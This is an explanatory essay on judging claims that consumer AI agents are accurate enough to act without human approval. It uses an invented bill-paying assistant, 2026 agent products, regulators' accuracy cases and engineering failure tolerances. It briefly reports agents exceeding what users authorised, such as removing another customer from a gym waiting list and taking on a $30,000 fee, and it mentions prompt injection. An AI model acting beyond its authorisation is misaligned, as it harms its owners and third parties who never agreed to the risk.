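# Judging claims that AI is accurate enough to act unsupervised in consumer products

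## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI system acts unsupervised when its output takes effect without a person first approving that particular action or answer. Until recently, consumer assistants had few chances to act because they mostly gave advice. A chatbot suggested a restaurant, and a person rang to book the table. The decision to act stayed with the consumer, as The Indian Express observed in an article on delegation to AI. In 2026 the large AI companies began to sell assistants, usually called "agents", that take a goal and carry out the steps themselves, such as writing an email, moving an appointment or filling a shopping basket. A company that wants people to stop checking those steps often argues that its models have become accurate enough. "Accurate enough" can mean several things, some much easier to prove than others.

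### What the agents of 2026 do without asking

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud and asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). It searches and plans without asking first. HotNews, a Romanian news site, gives the examples of arranging trip logistics and looking for ways to cut a bill.

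Google's Gemini Spark works inside Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other connected services. Its help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, lists actions that should trigger a request for confirmation, including sending communications, modifying data, making purchases and submitting web forms. Google's launch post for Australia, *Introducing Gemini Spark*, gives a shorter list, "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". One of the post's sample prompts has Spark automatically copy every new booking confirmation into a spreadsheet. Adding those rows modifies the user's data, which is on the help page's list but not the launch post's. Google also warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline.

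OpenAI announced its agents, Dots, at the end of September 2026. When a dot has no other task, it researches in the background through read-only connections, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Its other permissions depend largely on the owner's settings. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes custom rules that sort actions into those a dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf* reports that changing a password or permanently deleting data requires explicit consent. Before a dot pays through OpenAI's Wallet feature, the owner reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *release notes*.

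Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet on 21 October 2026. Every morning, without being asked, Duet reads its owner's mail and calendar, ranks what needs attention and drafts replies. In the launch announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic promised that Duet would ask before sending a message, paying, signing or deleting. Its later safety post is slightly less strict, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). The post requires approval for "potentially sensitive" messages, which seems to let Duet send routine ones without asking. Duet will not do some things even with approval, such as trading securities or moving money between bank accounts.

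So according to their makers and to reporters, none of the four normally spends its owner's money without being asked. They do read, search, sort, draft and sometimes edit unasked. A company that wants to add another kind of action to that list needs a reason, and accuracy is the obvious one to give.

### The terms, with a bill-paying assistant as the example

Suppose an assistant pays household bills. It goes through its owner's mail, finds each bill, works out the payee, the amount and the due date, and pays. A household has ten bills a month, so 120 payments a year. The maker announces that the assistant is 99 per cent accurate and proposes to drop the approval step. (The assistant and all its figures are invented.)

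*Accuracy* is the share of tasks or answers that are correct on a stated test. Here it might mean that the assistant correctly handled 990 of 1,000 bills collected by its maker. The same assistant could have a different accuracy on a different 1,000 bills.

*Reliability* is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how bounded its failures are. Suppose two systems pay bills with 99 per cent accuracy. One leaves one bill in every hundred unpaid and notifies its owner that it could not read it. The other pays every bill promptly but puts the decimal point in the wrong place on one in every hundred. Few people would trust the second with their bank account, even though both are equally accurate.

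The difference between them lies in *harmful errors*, meaning errors that lose someone money or data, or harm their health, privacy or rights, rather than only leaving a task undone. The unpaid bill with a warning attached is only a task left undone. The overpayment is a harmful error, and so is a bill that the assistant skips without warning, once the late fee arrives. The person harmed need not be the assistant's owner. The Indian Express reports that an agent removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to move its owner up.

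*Exposure* is the amount of use over which errors could have happened. For the bill payer the natural unit is the payment; for other products it may be a session, a patient or a mile. The *field rate* is then

field rate = harmful errors ÷ exposure in real use.

If 10,000 households use the assistant for a year, they generate 1.2 million payments. If 300 of those payments do harm, the field rate is 300 ÷ 1,200,000, or one in 4,000. Calculating this rate requires both numbers, so a headline about 300 botched payments or a boast about 1.2 million payments is not enough on its own. The field rate and the one-in-a-hundred failure rate on the maker's test can't substitute for each other, because one counts harmful payments and the other counts test failures, over different bills.

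The *human benchmark* is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. People forget bills, pay them twice and fall for forged invoices, so zero errors is rarely the right standard for the assistant. The conditions matter a good deal, because a householder who has the paperwork and can phone the water company is doing a different task from someone who gets a scanned page and ten seconds.

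A *base rate* is how often claims of the same kind have turned out to be true. If companies had announced twenty times before that a product could safely handle household money alone, and five of those announcements had held up, the base rate would be 25 per cent. That would be a sensible degree of belief to start from before looking at the new vendor's evidence. The hard part is deciding which earlier cases are of the same kind. The chosen set is called the *reference class*.

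### Degrees of supervision

Products usually offer several degrees of supervision. Claude in Chrome, an extension through which Anthropic's model operates a web browser, has several settings. Anthropic describes a manual mode, in which Claude pauses for approval before each action; an automatic mode, in which the system reviews each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe and asks when needed; and a mode that skips approvals, in which neither a person nor the system checks the actions. In November 2025, according to its *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic also added an option to approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out within those bounds. Users can also review some actions afterwards. When Gemini Spark changes something in a Google document or calendar, its confirmation includes a link the owner can use to reverse the change.

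The owner of the bill-paying assistant could approve each payment as it comes up, approve a list of payees at the start of the month, or read through the statement at the end of the month. A second program could compare each payment with past bills and stop any unusual ones. The assistant could also pay bills without any of these checks.

Only approval of each payment counts as supervision in the strict sense. An owner who has approved "pay the electricity company" has not approved paying it $840 instead of $84. An owner who reads the statement finds out after the money has left. However good the second program is, it is not a person, and its reliability also has to be proved. These looser arrangements are not necessarily bad, but their safety depends on error rates, whereas approving each payment gives a person the chance to say no. Sometimes that protection is weak. Help Net Security reports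 that Anthropic itself calls approval fatigue a serious issue in Duet, because people who get too many requests learn to tap through them.

The same definition should cover answers, because a wrong answer can cause the same loss as a wrong action. In November 2026 Anthropic began to offer a feature that links bank, card, loan and investment accounts to Claude, so that people can see their balances and ask questions about their own money. No one reviews the answers before they appear. If the assistant wrongly tells someone that their electricity bill is already paid, they do nothing and owe the same late fee as if a bill-paying agent had failed to pay it. HotNews draws the usual contrast that people can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's wrong purchase has consequences. That contrast is fair for restaurant tips but much less convincing when people ask because they do not know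 the answer.

### Four forms of the claim

"Accurate enough" covers at least four different statements, and each calls for different evidence.

| Form of the claim | As a maker might put it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy has passed a threshold | "It gets 99 per cent of bills right." | The test and how closely it resembles real bills; how many of the failures were harmful; a reason for the threshold |
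| The system beats people at the task | "It makes fewer mistakes than you do." | A human benchmark on the same bills, with a description of who the people were |
| The system beats the person who would have checked it | "You would have approved the bad payments anyway." | The share of bad payments that the person blocks and the share that the replacement blocks; how often the assistant proposes one |
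| The system has improved by some multiple | "It makes a tenth of the mistakes it made last year." | The starting rate; the same test on both occasions |

Judging a threshold requires knowing how the maker chose it. A maker can argue for 99 per cent by deriving it from what a wrong payment costs, but not by pointing out that the latest model happens to reach it.

A maker that compares its system with people, instead of using a threshold, can choose which people, so the test may be less demanding than it sounds. A bookkeeper sets a much higher standard than a tired parent. A system can also make fewer mistakes than people in total but more of the harmful ones, if most of people's mistakes are late payments and most of the system's are payments to strangers.

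Comparison with the checker is the form that Anthropic used in August 2026, when it made automatic review the default in its programming tool Claude Code and argued that this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports. A claim like this is about the check alone, and the harm that gets through depends on the assistant as well:

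harmful actions that get through = rate at which the assistant proposes them × (1 − share that the check blocks).

If the bill payer proposes a bad payment once in 200 times, an owner who blocks half of these lets through one in 400. An automatic check that blocks 80 per cent lets through one in 1,000, so the claim is true and the household is better off. If the same check is used with a cheaper assistant that proposes a bad payment once in 50 times, one in 250 gets through. The claim about the check is still true, but this is worse than the one in 400 that the careless owner let through with the better assistant.

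Knowing that a new version makes a tenth of the mistakes is not enough to work out its error rate. The rate could have fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred, or from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and only the second sounds much like a case for letting an assistant use a bank account unsupervised. Vendors sometimes leave out even the multiple. Mint reports that when OpenAI launched Dots, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the underlying model as the one that most closely follows human directions. That ranks the model against OpenAI's others but gives no rate for any of them. People may also trust an improved assistant with tasks they used to do themselves, such as dealing with a disputed medical bill, and can then see more errors than before even though the assistant is better.

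### Three inferences inside "accurate enough"

Whichever form the claim takes, concluding from a test result that an AI can act unsupervised requires three inferences: from the test score to performance on the real task, from that performance to the error rate in mass use, and from that error rate to whether the harm is acceptable. A maker can get any one of these wrong even if the other two are right.

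A good test score is a poor guide to performance on the real task when the test leaves out what makes the task hard or scores the wrong thing. A test of clean, typed bills leaves out last month's credit note and the fraudulent invoice. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot in Davos. The agent got him one for a $30,000 fee that he could not afford. A test that recorded only whether the agent obtained the slot would have counted this as a success. Skill at one kind of work is also weak evidence of skill at another. Anthropic pitches Duet to professionals for tasks as advanced as financial forecasts and web apps, but acknowledges that it is less effective at personal tasks such as booking tickets, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

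Even if the maker tests on real bills with real households and gets good results, the product can still fail in mass use. A few hundred volunteers will not meet the rare cases that several million households meet every week. They will also attract few criminals. Google's help page for Spark describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page, email or document that the agent will read. An attacker has little reason to hide instructions in an invoice until the product is popular. Because all the households run the same software, one faulty update can also produce the same wrong payment everywhere at once, which is very unlikely when people pay their own bills. Mint reports that OpenAI found no severe breaches in its own testing of Dots, but did find some violations of moderate severity, in which a dot went beyond what its user had authorised. These results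 are mildly reassuring, but how much so depends on how many trials OpenAI ran and how closely they resembled ordinary use, because even a rare fault will turn up somewhere among millions of users.

The last step, from error rate to acceptable harm, can fail even when everyone agrees on the rate. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, a million households that each make 120 payments a year would have 120,000 bad payments a year. If most of these are small overpayments that the payee refunds within a week, many people might accept them in exchange for never thinking about bills again. If some are missed insurance premiums that the owner discovers only after a fire, the same rate may be unacceptable. The *tolerable error rate*, the highest rate of harmful error at which acting unsupervised is still acceptable, therefore depends on what is at stake and can't be determined by measuring the model.

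Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on who pays for the errors. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error, at least with specified agents, CBS News reports. This protection makes a given error rate easier for the cardholder to accept, but it doesn't lower the rate or help with a lapsed policy or a leaked document. Other parties may reject an error rate that both the owner and the maker accept. Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are among the American banks that have begun to restrict agents' access to customer accounts, according to HotNews, partly because a bank cannot easily tell whether the customer ordered a payment or the agent misunderstood.

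## Restating a vendor's claim so that it can be tested

Suppose the maker of the bill-paying assistant advertises it as "99 per cent accurate, so you need not check". Most people would take this to mean that one payment in a hundred goes wrong, or 1.2 a year for a household that makes 120. But the slogan doesn't commit the maker to that figure, or to any other. To turn it into something that a test could prove wrong, a reader needs answers to seven questions:

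1. What does the maker count as an error?
2. Per what unit: step, payment, month or customer?
3. On which inputs, and with which version of the model?
4. Who measured, and who paid for the measuring?
5. Compared with what?
6. Which people still step in?
7. What does the maker's own small print advise?

For the bill payer, any one of these answers can change the implied harm about tenfold.

### How much each answer can change

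The 99 per cent comes from a test in which the assistant got 10 of 1,000 bills wrong. If it left nine of those ten unpaid and told the owner, only one did harm, and a household can expect a harmful error about once in eight years. If all ten were payments to the wrong company, it can expect more than one a year. The error count may also be too low if the test starts from bills a person has already found in the mail, because it then leaves out any the assistant would have overlooked.

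The unit matters just as much. If 99 *months* in 100 pass without a mistake and each month has ten bills, only about one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a tenth of the rate the slogan implies. If the maker is counting *steps*, such as reading the amount or choosing the payee, a payment that takes ten steps will go wrong nearly one time in ten.

Inputs differ in difficulty. The assistant might fail on one typed utility bill in a hundred and on one handwritten plumber's invoice in ten, so a household that receives mostly handwritten invoices could see close to ten times the advertised error rate. The error rate also depends on the version of the model. A maker can test its largest model and then serve most customers a cheaper one, or replace the model a month after the test and keep making the same claim.

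A maker that marks its own test can also decide which bills to count. Suppose it collected 1,100 bills, then threw out 100 as illegible, and the assistant had got all 100 wrong. The maker would report 10 failures in 1,000, or 1 per cent, when the full result is 110 in 1,100, or 10 per cent. This can happen without anyone lying, since some of those bills probably were hard to read. It is more worrying for the maker to choose the bills than to pay for the test, because an outside auditor paid by the maker can still draw the sample.

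An assistant that gets one payment in 100 wrong will make a tenth as many mistakes as a household that used to get one in ten wrong, but ten times as many as a household that used to get one in 1,000 wrong. Anthropic at least specifies a baseline when it compares its automatic review with an average user.

A published error rate can leave out most of a model's errors if people correct them first. If the maker's employees correct nine of every ten wrong payments before the money leaves, a published rate of 1 per cent means the model gets 10 per cent wrong. Customers will face that higher rate if the maker decides it can no longer afford those employees.

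The maker might ask owners, in the assistant's terms of service, to confirm every new payee and every unusual amount, and its estimate of harm might assume that they do. If nine in ten bad payments are of these kinds, and a careful owner would stop them, an owner who believes "you need not check" will suffer ten times as many bad payments as the careful one. Owners also can't rely on an agent always to ask for confirmation when it should. OpenAI's own tests found that ChatGPT Agent, an assistant it released in 2025, asked in 91 per cent of the cases that required it, according to the NZ Herald. OpenAI's Sam Altman advised people to give agents only the minimum access that a task needs. Visa told the newspaper that if a cardholder has stored payment details and enrolled in an AI service, this may count as consent to future purchases.

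These answers can also combine, so the same slogan can fit two very different products. If the 99 per cent is the share of months without a mistake, and one mistake in ten does harm, the household can expect a harmful error about once in 80 years. If it is the share of payments that are right after employees have corrected them, and the maker then dismisses those employees, the household can expect a bad payment every month.

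A version of the claim that somebody could test would read something like this:

> An outside auditor, paid by the maker, randomly selected 20,000 of the bills that subscribers received in spring 2026. Version 3.2 of the assistant handled these bills with no employee or customer stepping in, and it paid 20 of them wrongly or late. A year earlier, 60 of 20,000 bills for the same households were paid wrongly or late. The terms of service don't ask owners to check anything further.

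The restated claim may still be false, but a sceptic can now test it by drawing another sample, running the same version of the product on it and counting the errors.

### People inside the automatic product

Of these things, outsiders have the most trouble finding out whether people still step in, because a customer who gets a haircut appointment can't tell whether the AI or a person made the call.

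In September 2026 Reuters reported that Meta had been testing a "human concierge" for its AI agent Muse (*Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, carried by The Business Times). Muse had just begun to phone American businesses for its users, to book appointments or ask for quotes. For half of Meta's employees, the agent could now pass a request to a trained contractor, who made the call. In an internal post seen by Reuters, a Meta vice-president wrote that human callers could bring the success rate to between 95 and 98 per cent in some tests, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calling. Reuters gives no figure for the AI calls, so a reader can't tell how much the contractors improved the success rate.

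Part of the shortfall had little to do with accuracy. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. Calls like this fail harmlessly, since the errand just remains undone. The contractors, however, introduced new ways of doing harm that a success rate does not measure. Employees worried that private information would leak to a call centre, and one found in a transcript that the person calling on his behalf had made a racist reference.

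In Meta's defence, the contractors' calls were an internal test and not a hidden part of every public Muse call, according to Gulf News in *Meta tests humans to handle some calls*. The vice-president conceded that "it was a miss" to start without proper disclosures, and said that Meta had rolled the feature back. A spokesman promised disclosures before any public release. Muse can also complete at least some calls without human help. Digital Trends' *Meta’s Muse says it’s AI* cites a Meta researcher who said the agent got through a phone menu, waited on hold and settled a customer-service problem with the representative. Still, companies have a reason to keep quiet about using humans in this way. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal warning that the press might conclude "their AI is not good enough so they still need humans".

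Google had run into the same difficulty with Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and other businesses to make bookings. Its research paper had said that Duplex could complete the majority of its tasks autonomously. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* cites what Google told The New York Times in 2019: about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller, and 15 per cent of the calls that the AI began needed a person to intervene. People therefore had a part in about 36 calls in every 100 (25, plus 15 per cent of the other 75). The remaining 64 are a majority, but few readers of Google's claim would have guessed that people were involved in more than a third of the calls.

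Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, used human checkers at a different point in the process. In November 2024 it launched a shopping feature in the United States that placed orders on a user's behalf. Shivam reports that TechCrunch tried to buy toothpaste with it. The first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. Perplexity acknowledged "human oversight providing occasional support", partly to avoid buying the wrong product, but did not disclose how often its checkers intervened. Wrong purchases are the harmful errors in shopping, so a low rate of them would have reflected the software and the checkers together, and nobody outside the company could have worked out how accurate the software was alone.

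In some products the customer is the person who steps in. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, for example, handed control back to the user when it met a problem it couldn't solve. This is sensible, but it means that accuracy can be calculated in two ways. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, hands back 200 and completes 792 of the remaining 800 correctly. It is 99 per cent accurate on the tasks it finished and 79 per cent accurate on all the tasks it was given. The first figure may matter to someone deciding whether to stop checking the agent's work, but someone who wants to leave it to work unattended needs the second.

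### Accuracy claims before the authorities

Regulators have challenged a few advertised accuracy figures. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, challenged the claim because of the kind of text it was based on. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online. The model scored 98.3 per cent on academic text, but the students' best result on a mixture of human and AI writing from outside academia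 was 74.5 per cent. The change of text raised the error rate from 1.7 to 25.5 per cent, a factor of fifteen.

A regulator's headline figure needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's. Accounts of the case usually contrast the 98 per cent claimed with 53 per cent found, and the FTC's settlement announcement also described 53 per cent as the accuracy on general-purpose content. But in the complaint, 53.2 per cent is the share of *AI-written* non-academic texts that the model recognised as AI-written, so the fair comparison with 98.3 is 74.5. None of these figures measures how often the tool mistook human writing for AI writing, the error a student would fear most. If half the texts in the test were human-written, and the 53.2 and 74.5 figures come from the same run, the model was right about roughly 96 per cent of the human-written ones.

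The complaint compares Workado's advertisement with publicly available results and cites no test by the FTC. The final order, which the Commission approved 3-0, forbids Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that Workado must describe that evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. It is still unclear how much testing satisfies this standard. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected that companies would probably need information about both the training and the testing of their models.

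Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement the AI has made up.) According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the state's investigation found this and similar figures "likely inaccurate". The announcement gives no corrected rate. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its number, and that the attorney general's office did not respond when asked how it had investigated.

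Pieces did explain its method. It picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed and corrected the flagged ones. The weak point is the second AI. If it flagged only one severe hallucination in ten, the physician would never see the other nine, and the true rate would be ten times the measured one. To rule this out, a physician would have to read some of the unflagged summaries. It also matters whether the published rate counts hallucinations before or after the physician's corrections. The public record doesn't show whether Pieces was right or wrong, and the settlement's remedy fits that uncertainty. Pieces paid no penalty, but it must disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric it advertises.

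Two FTC cases from 2026 involved cruder claims, and neither seems to have depended on a measured error rate. In March the agency announced a settlement that bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities, mainly over promises of earnings, business growth and refunds (National Law Review, *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges*, 2026). In August it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over "Active Listening", a marketing service they had sold as AI-powered (FTC, 2026).

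The FTC has also narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could produce fake customer reviews. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the FTC does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about it. Holland & Knight (2026) gave the same account in August. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, but it concerns companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers. It doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, according to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output*. Consumers therefore can't assume that somebody has checked a figure just because it is still on the vendor's website.

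### What a vendor can reasonably publish

Vendors have decent reasons for advertising a single figure. Someone choosing between two apps won't read a test report, and a hospital's purchasing department wants a number it can compare with a competitor's. Pieces pointed out that there was no industry-wide standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries, and that it had spent several years building its own. Vendors also have an incentive to be vague, because a regulator can challenge a published rate more easily than the phrase "highly accurate".

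Some developers do publish unflattering results. OpenAI published its 91 per cent figure when it could have said only that its agent asks before important actions. A better example is the Norwegian students, who reported that their detector did badly outside academic writing. Without that report, the FTC would have had to run its own tests or take Workado's word. Results like these deserve more trust than a slogan, although a developer that admits one weakness may still have missed others.

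A single figure on the front page does no harm if the details are one click away. The most useful details are the number of harmful errors and the number of payments checked, with the definition of a harmful error and a few graded examples. The rule for choosing the test cases and the number of cases the maker excluded come next. The maker should give the model version and the date, and repeat the test when it changes the model. It should also publish the share of tasks in which an employee, a contractor or the customer intervened, and the results with and without those interventions. The Workado and Pieces orders already require some of this, but neither, as described, requires the intervention rate, which would have been the most informative figure for Duplex's and Perplexity's customers. Privacy is a fair objection to publishing people's actual bills or medical records, but an outside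 auditor could still draw the sample, grade it in confidence and publish the counts.

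## Setting the error rate that the stakes allow

In the restated claim, the auditor found that the bill-paying assistant got 20 payments in 20,000 wrong, or one in 1,000. Whether an owner should stop checking depends on that rate and on how much a bad payment costs, how much work the assistant saves and how much work the checking takes. If the last three are expressed in dollars, two short calculations give the tolerable error rate.

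### Two tests

Let p be the probability that an action does harm, L the loss when it does, V the value to the owner of having the task done, r the cost of one review, and d the reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful actions that the review blocks).

An owner who lets the assistant act alone gains V from each task and loses pL on average. This beats not using the assistant only if

pL < V, or p < V ÷ L.

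Now add a review. The owner pays r for every action, good or bad, and the share 1 − d of the harmful ones still gets through, so each task is worth V − r − p(1 − d)L. Without the review it is worth V − pL. The second amount is larger only if the review costs more than the harm it prevents, that is, if r > pdL. So the owner should drop the review only if

p < r ÷ (dL).

Suppose the owner values an hour at $30. Paying a bill by hand takes two minutes, so V is $1, and reviewing a proposed payment takes one minute, so r is $0.50. Assume that a careful owner catches 90 per cent of bad payments and a careless one 15 per cent. Measuring the real rate would require planting bad payments and counting how many the owner stops. The loss might be a $20 late fee, $300 paid to the wrong company, or $30,000, the fee for a Davos speaking slot that an agent secured for a user who couldn't afford it.

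| Loss from one error | Highest p at which acting alone beats not using the assistant | Highest p at which to drop a careful review | Highest p at which to drop a careless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 2.8% | 17% |
| $300 | 0.33% | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| $30,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 9,000 |

If the assistant makes one bad payment in 1,000, it can act alone when the typical loss is $20 or $300. When the typical loss is $30,000, its error rate is 54 times the highest rate at which a careful owner would stop checking.

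### Why a useless review does not justify acting alone

The careless owner's limits are six times as loose as the careful owner's because the careless owner's review prevents so little harm that it is rarely worth fifty cents. The difference does not depend on how much the careless owner can afford to lose.

A maker can easily turn this into a bad argument. Suppose the assistant makes a $300 mistake in 0.8 per cent of payments. That is below the 1.1 per cent limit in the last column, so the maker can truthfully tell a careless owner that reviewing is a waste of time. But these are the owner's average results per payment:

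- with no review, a loss of $1.40
- with a careless review, a loss of $1.54
- with a careful review, a gain of $0.26
- paying the bill by hand, zero

Dropping the careless review saves 14 cents a payment, but the owner still loses money by using the assistant. They should either review payments properly or go back to paying their own bills. A vendor that argues its system is at least as safe as a user clicking through prompts has addressed only the second test. It still has to show that the action passes the first.

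With these prices, the first test is stricter whenever the owner catches fewer than half of the bad payments (in general, whenever d is below r ÷ V). So a maker can rely less on a comparison with human reviewers when those reviewers catch fewer bad payments.

An owner who knows the error rate can use the same tests to calculate a spending limit. At one error in 1,000, a careful owner should review any payment that could lose more than about $560, which is r ÷ (dp). Most people seem to want a limit of this kind. In an American Express survey, 52 per cent of American consumers were comfortable letting an agent buy cheap everyday items, but only 15 per cent were comfortable with expensive ones such as electronics. The limit assumes that p is the same for all payments, but p may well be higher for large ones. Large bills are rarer, so the maker has probably tested fewer of them, and they attract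 more fraud.

The value of p also depends on which mistakes are counted. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent in the Davos case, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. That may be the cause here, but the user still owes $30,000. If ordinary customers often give conflicting instructions, the maker has to count the resulting mistakes. Lee seems to apply a threshold that depends on the stakes. He said that agents are capable of normal consumer shopping, but that his company doesn't recommend using them for it yet.

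### What ten million users change

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, takes five actions a day for each of them and does harm once in 100,000 actions. It will make 500 harmful errors a day, or about 182,000 a year, but each user can expect only one in 55 years. Most users will therefore truthfully report that the assistant has never harmed them, and the next customer can learn very little from those reports.

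Five hundred errors a day don't by themselves show that the product is unsafe, because the benefits have grown as well. If each action is worth $1 to its user, the assistant produces $50 million of value a day. The errors would cost $150,000 a day at $300 each and $15 million at $30,000 each, so the product passes the first test in either case.

Many people would still reasonably object to the last case, because every day 500 households lose a sum that most of them can't spare so that millions of others can save two minutes. The first test shows only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Actually compensating them would require someone to collect 30 cents per action and pay it to the people who lost money.

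Scale also creates practical problems that no single household would notice. If each error takes an employee an hour to sort out, 500 errors a day will keep more than 60 people busy full time. A faulty update could cause a year's worth of errors in one afternoon, when the maker has only enough staff to handle 500 a day and the banks have had no warning.

### Losses that an average hides

L is an average, and for some kinds of loss the average is hard to measure or is the wrong thing to look at.

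Even a reversible error gets reversed only if someone notices it. Suppose the assistant pays $840 on an $84 bill. An owner who spots the error spends half an hour on the phone, worth $15, and gets the money back. An owner who doesn't spot it loses $756. If 95 per cent of owners spot it, the average loss, L, is about $52. If owners stop reading their statements because the assistant seems so reliable, and only half spot it, L rises to about $386. Removing one check can therefore raise L even if the assistant's accuracy hasn't changed.

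When a loss is irreversible, waiting has a value that the tests leave out. An owner who doesn't delete a folder today can still delete it tomorrow, but can't recover it once it's deleted. The dollar figure for such a loss may also not reflect a real price, since people can't buy back lost family photographs for any amount.

*Heavy-tailed* losses are those in which a few rare cases account for much of the total. If 999 out of 1,000 harmful errors cost $20 each and the other one, a lapsed insurance policy before a fire, costs $300,000, the true average is about $320. A maker that has seen only 100 harmful errors has a 90 per cent chance of having seen no fire, in which case it will estimate the average at $20 and set its tolerable error rate 16 times too high, even though its data are accurate. The problem is worse for some distributions, where the average never settles because larger losses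 keep turning up.

A large loss also hurts more than the same amount spread over many small ones. Textbooks commonly assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, a household with $40,000 that loses $30,000 at once suffers as much as it would from about $55,000 of small losses spread over many years, if its wealth otherwise held steady. The careful owner's limit for a $30,000 error then tightens from one in 54,000 to about one in 100,000.

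An agent's errors can also cause losses to other people. The customer whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list got none of the convenience and never agreed to the risk. An owner who counts only their own losses would set L at zero and accept any error rate. For society's purposes, L has to include the customer's loss, but even then the calculation weighs the owner's convenience against a loss the customer never agreed to risk. It seems reasonable to be stricter when the people at risk have no say.

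### Tolerances in other fields

The failure rates below are the ones usually quoted from engineering, and they are harder to apply to AI in consumer products than they look. They are a natural place to start because engineers have set tolerable rates for dangerous machinery for decades.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*. At the lowest level, a protective function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than one time in 10 when called on. At the highest level, it must fail less than one time in 10,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limits range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours to one in 100 million hours.

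These levels rate the protection rather than the whole plant, so the closest equivalent in the bill-paying example is the household's check, not the assistant. With 120 payments a year and one in 1,000 of them bad, the check has a bad payment to stop about once in eight years, which makes it a rarely used safeguard. The careful owner, who misses one bad payment in ten, just fails to reach the lowest of the four levels, and the careless owner falls far short of it.

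In aviation, the usual target for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure of each type per billion flight hours. Actual crashes are more common because crews, weather and maintenance cause them too. The same number would mean little for a consumer assistant, because an action isn't comparable to an hour in the air with 200 people on board. At one harmful error per billion actions, the product with 50 million actions a day would do harm once every 20 days, which is far too strict a limit for errors like misfiled emails.

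Payment cards are a more familiar comparison. Worldwide estimates of card fraud usually come to less than ten cents per $100 spent, which is like losing one payment in 1,000, the same error rate as the bill payer's. Hardly anybody gives up their card over fraud, largely because the bank usually refunds them. An assistant's errors would come on top of that fraud, and refunds for them are much less certain.

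Setting a separate error rate for each severity of harm also works for consumer software, as does defining what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) makes that definition a condition of any valid reliability claim. It also counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects that it lacks the information to decide and passes the decision to a person. This is easier for consumer assistants than for aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air while the pilot asks a question. An assistant that pays bills can almost always leave an invoice it is unsure about until the evening.

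The very low failure rates transfer less well to AI. Engineers often reach them by combining parts that fail independently. If two such checks each miss one fault in 1,000, together they miss one in a million. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of the model may add much less protection than the multiplication suggests. Engineers are also wary of assigning software a failure probability. Aviation and IEC 61508 largely rely on strict development and testing methods for software, and reserve calculated rates for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. An assistant that reads email also faces strangers who are trying to trick it, which few machines do.

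### Who bears the loss

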